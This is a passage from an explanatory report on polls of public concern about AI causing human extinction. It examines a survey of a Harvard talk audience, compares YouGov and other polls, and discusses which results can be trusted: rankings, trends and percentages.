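The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each band, rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher band, six moved to a lower one and 54 did not move. The table groups people by how much they said they had already heard about the subject, and leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

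| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. This suggests the public's answers are also easy to change, since most people have presumably read less about the subject than this audience had. The fall among self-described experts is very weak evidence because it comes from two people.

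An estimate can be meaningful even if it changes. People should sometimes change their minds when they hear a new argument, and those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. But some people may have given a higher number out of politeness after listening to a speaker argue for one, even though their answers were anonymous, and the survey can't distinguish them from people who were persuaded. Like the Existential Risk Observatory's experiments with news stories, the survey had no comparison group. Nobody asked the audience again a week later, either, so the change may not have lasted.

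The results don't show what the public thinks. The respondents had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and almost half said they had already heard a great deal or were experts. Their median answer was around 50% before anyone spoke, compared with the 15% that Rethink Priorities estimated for American adults in 2023. The Harvard survey also asked a different question, which included disempowerment and ruled out most outside intervention.

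The audience was also unusually likely to agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the event, 93% agreed. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of undergraduates in 2024 at Harvard, where the talk was held.

### What can be trusted?

There is good evidence that people do not answer these questions at random. YouGov's two April 2023 polls had different designs but produced nearly the same result for AI. The research company Conjointly asked the same question in a third poll and, according to YouGov, got a similar result.

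Polls can agree with each other even when individuals' answers are unstable. If 1,000 people answered by tossing a coin, about half would say yes, and another 1,000 doing the same the next day would give almost the same result. Researchers could find out how many people give a stable answer only by interviewing the same people twice, with no discussion in between.

Better evidence comes from how people's answers differ between questions. In spring 2026, YouGov asked about 15 possible harms from AI other than extinction, such as deepfakes and the loss of privacy. The reinforcement of social biases concerned the fewest people, at 65%, but that was still 20 points more than extinction. If people had ticked "concerned" for anything bad about AI, extinction would have scored about as high as the rest.

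British respondents also distinguished between threats. After Russia invaded Ukraine, nuclear war was the only threat on YouGov's list that many more of them chose, so they had evidently not become more pessimistic about everything.

#### The ranking

The ranking of the threats is more reliable than the percentages, because an error that affects all the percentages alike doesn't change the ranking. Elsey and Moss's open survey of British adults produced much the same ranking as YouGov's list the year before. Nuclear war and climate change swapped places, but both remained ahead of pandemics, and AI remained well behind all three.

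The asteroid benchmark suggests that some errors affect one threat more than another. If people overestimate the risk from asteroids because they picture the dinosaurs, but have no such picture for AI, then AI ranks too low relative to asteroids. AI's ranking behind nuclear war is more reliable than its ranking behind an asteroid, because the gap is larger and appears in every format except the percentage question, where AI and nuclear war tied.

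#### The direction of change

Polls can also reliably show a change over time even if every result is too high. Suppose 18% of respondents give the same careless answer in every poll. A real rise of ten points among everyone else would still appear as a rise of about eight points overall. Careless answers make the change look smaller as long as they stay equally common.

Polls can be compared over time only if the wording stays the same. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) repeated the April question on November 20 with 1,989 adults, and 43% were concerned, down from 46%. That drop is small enough to be chance. The share who were "not at all concerned" rose from 17% in YouGov's first poll to 23%, which is harder to dismiss as chance. MarketingProfs reported a still lower level of concern for late 2024, which suggests that the drop was real.

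#### The number itself

The percentage of people who call extinction likely is the least reliable result. It depends on the question's wording, whether there is a deadline, and what people take "likely" to mean. Even numerical estimates can fall sharply when the researcher changes the scale, as the public's did when the Forecasting Research Institute offered odds and examples instead of percentages.

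The likelihoods people state also seem to partly reflect their general feelings about AI. When Clearer Thinking analysed 16 concerns about AI, a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers, and the average correlation between two concerns was 0.48. If worry about extinction follows the same pattern, a deepfake scandal could raise it without giving anyone a new reason to think extinction is likely.
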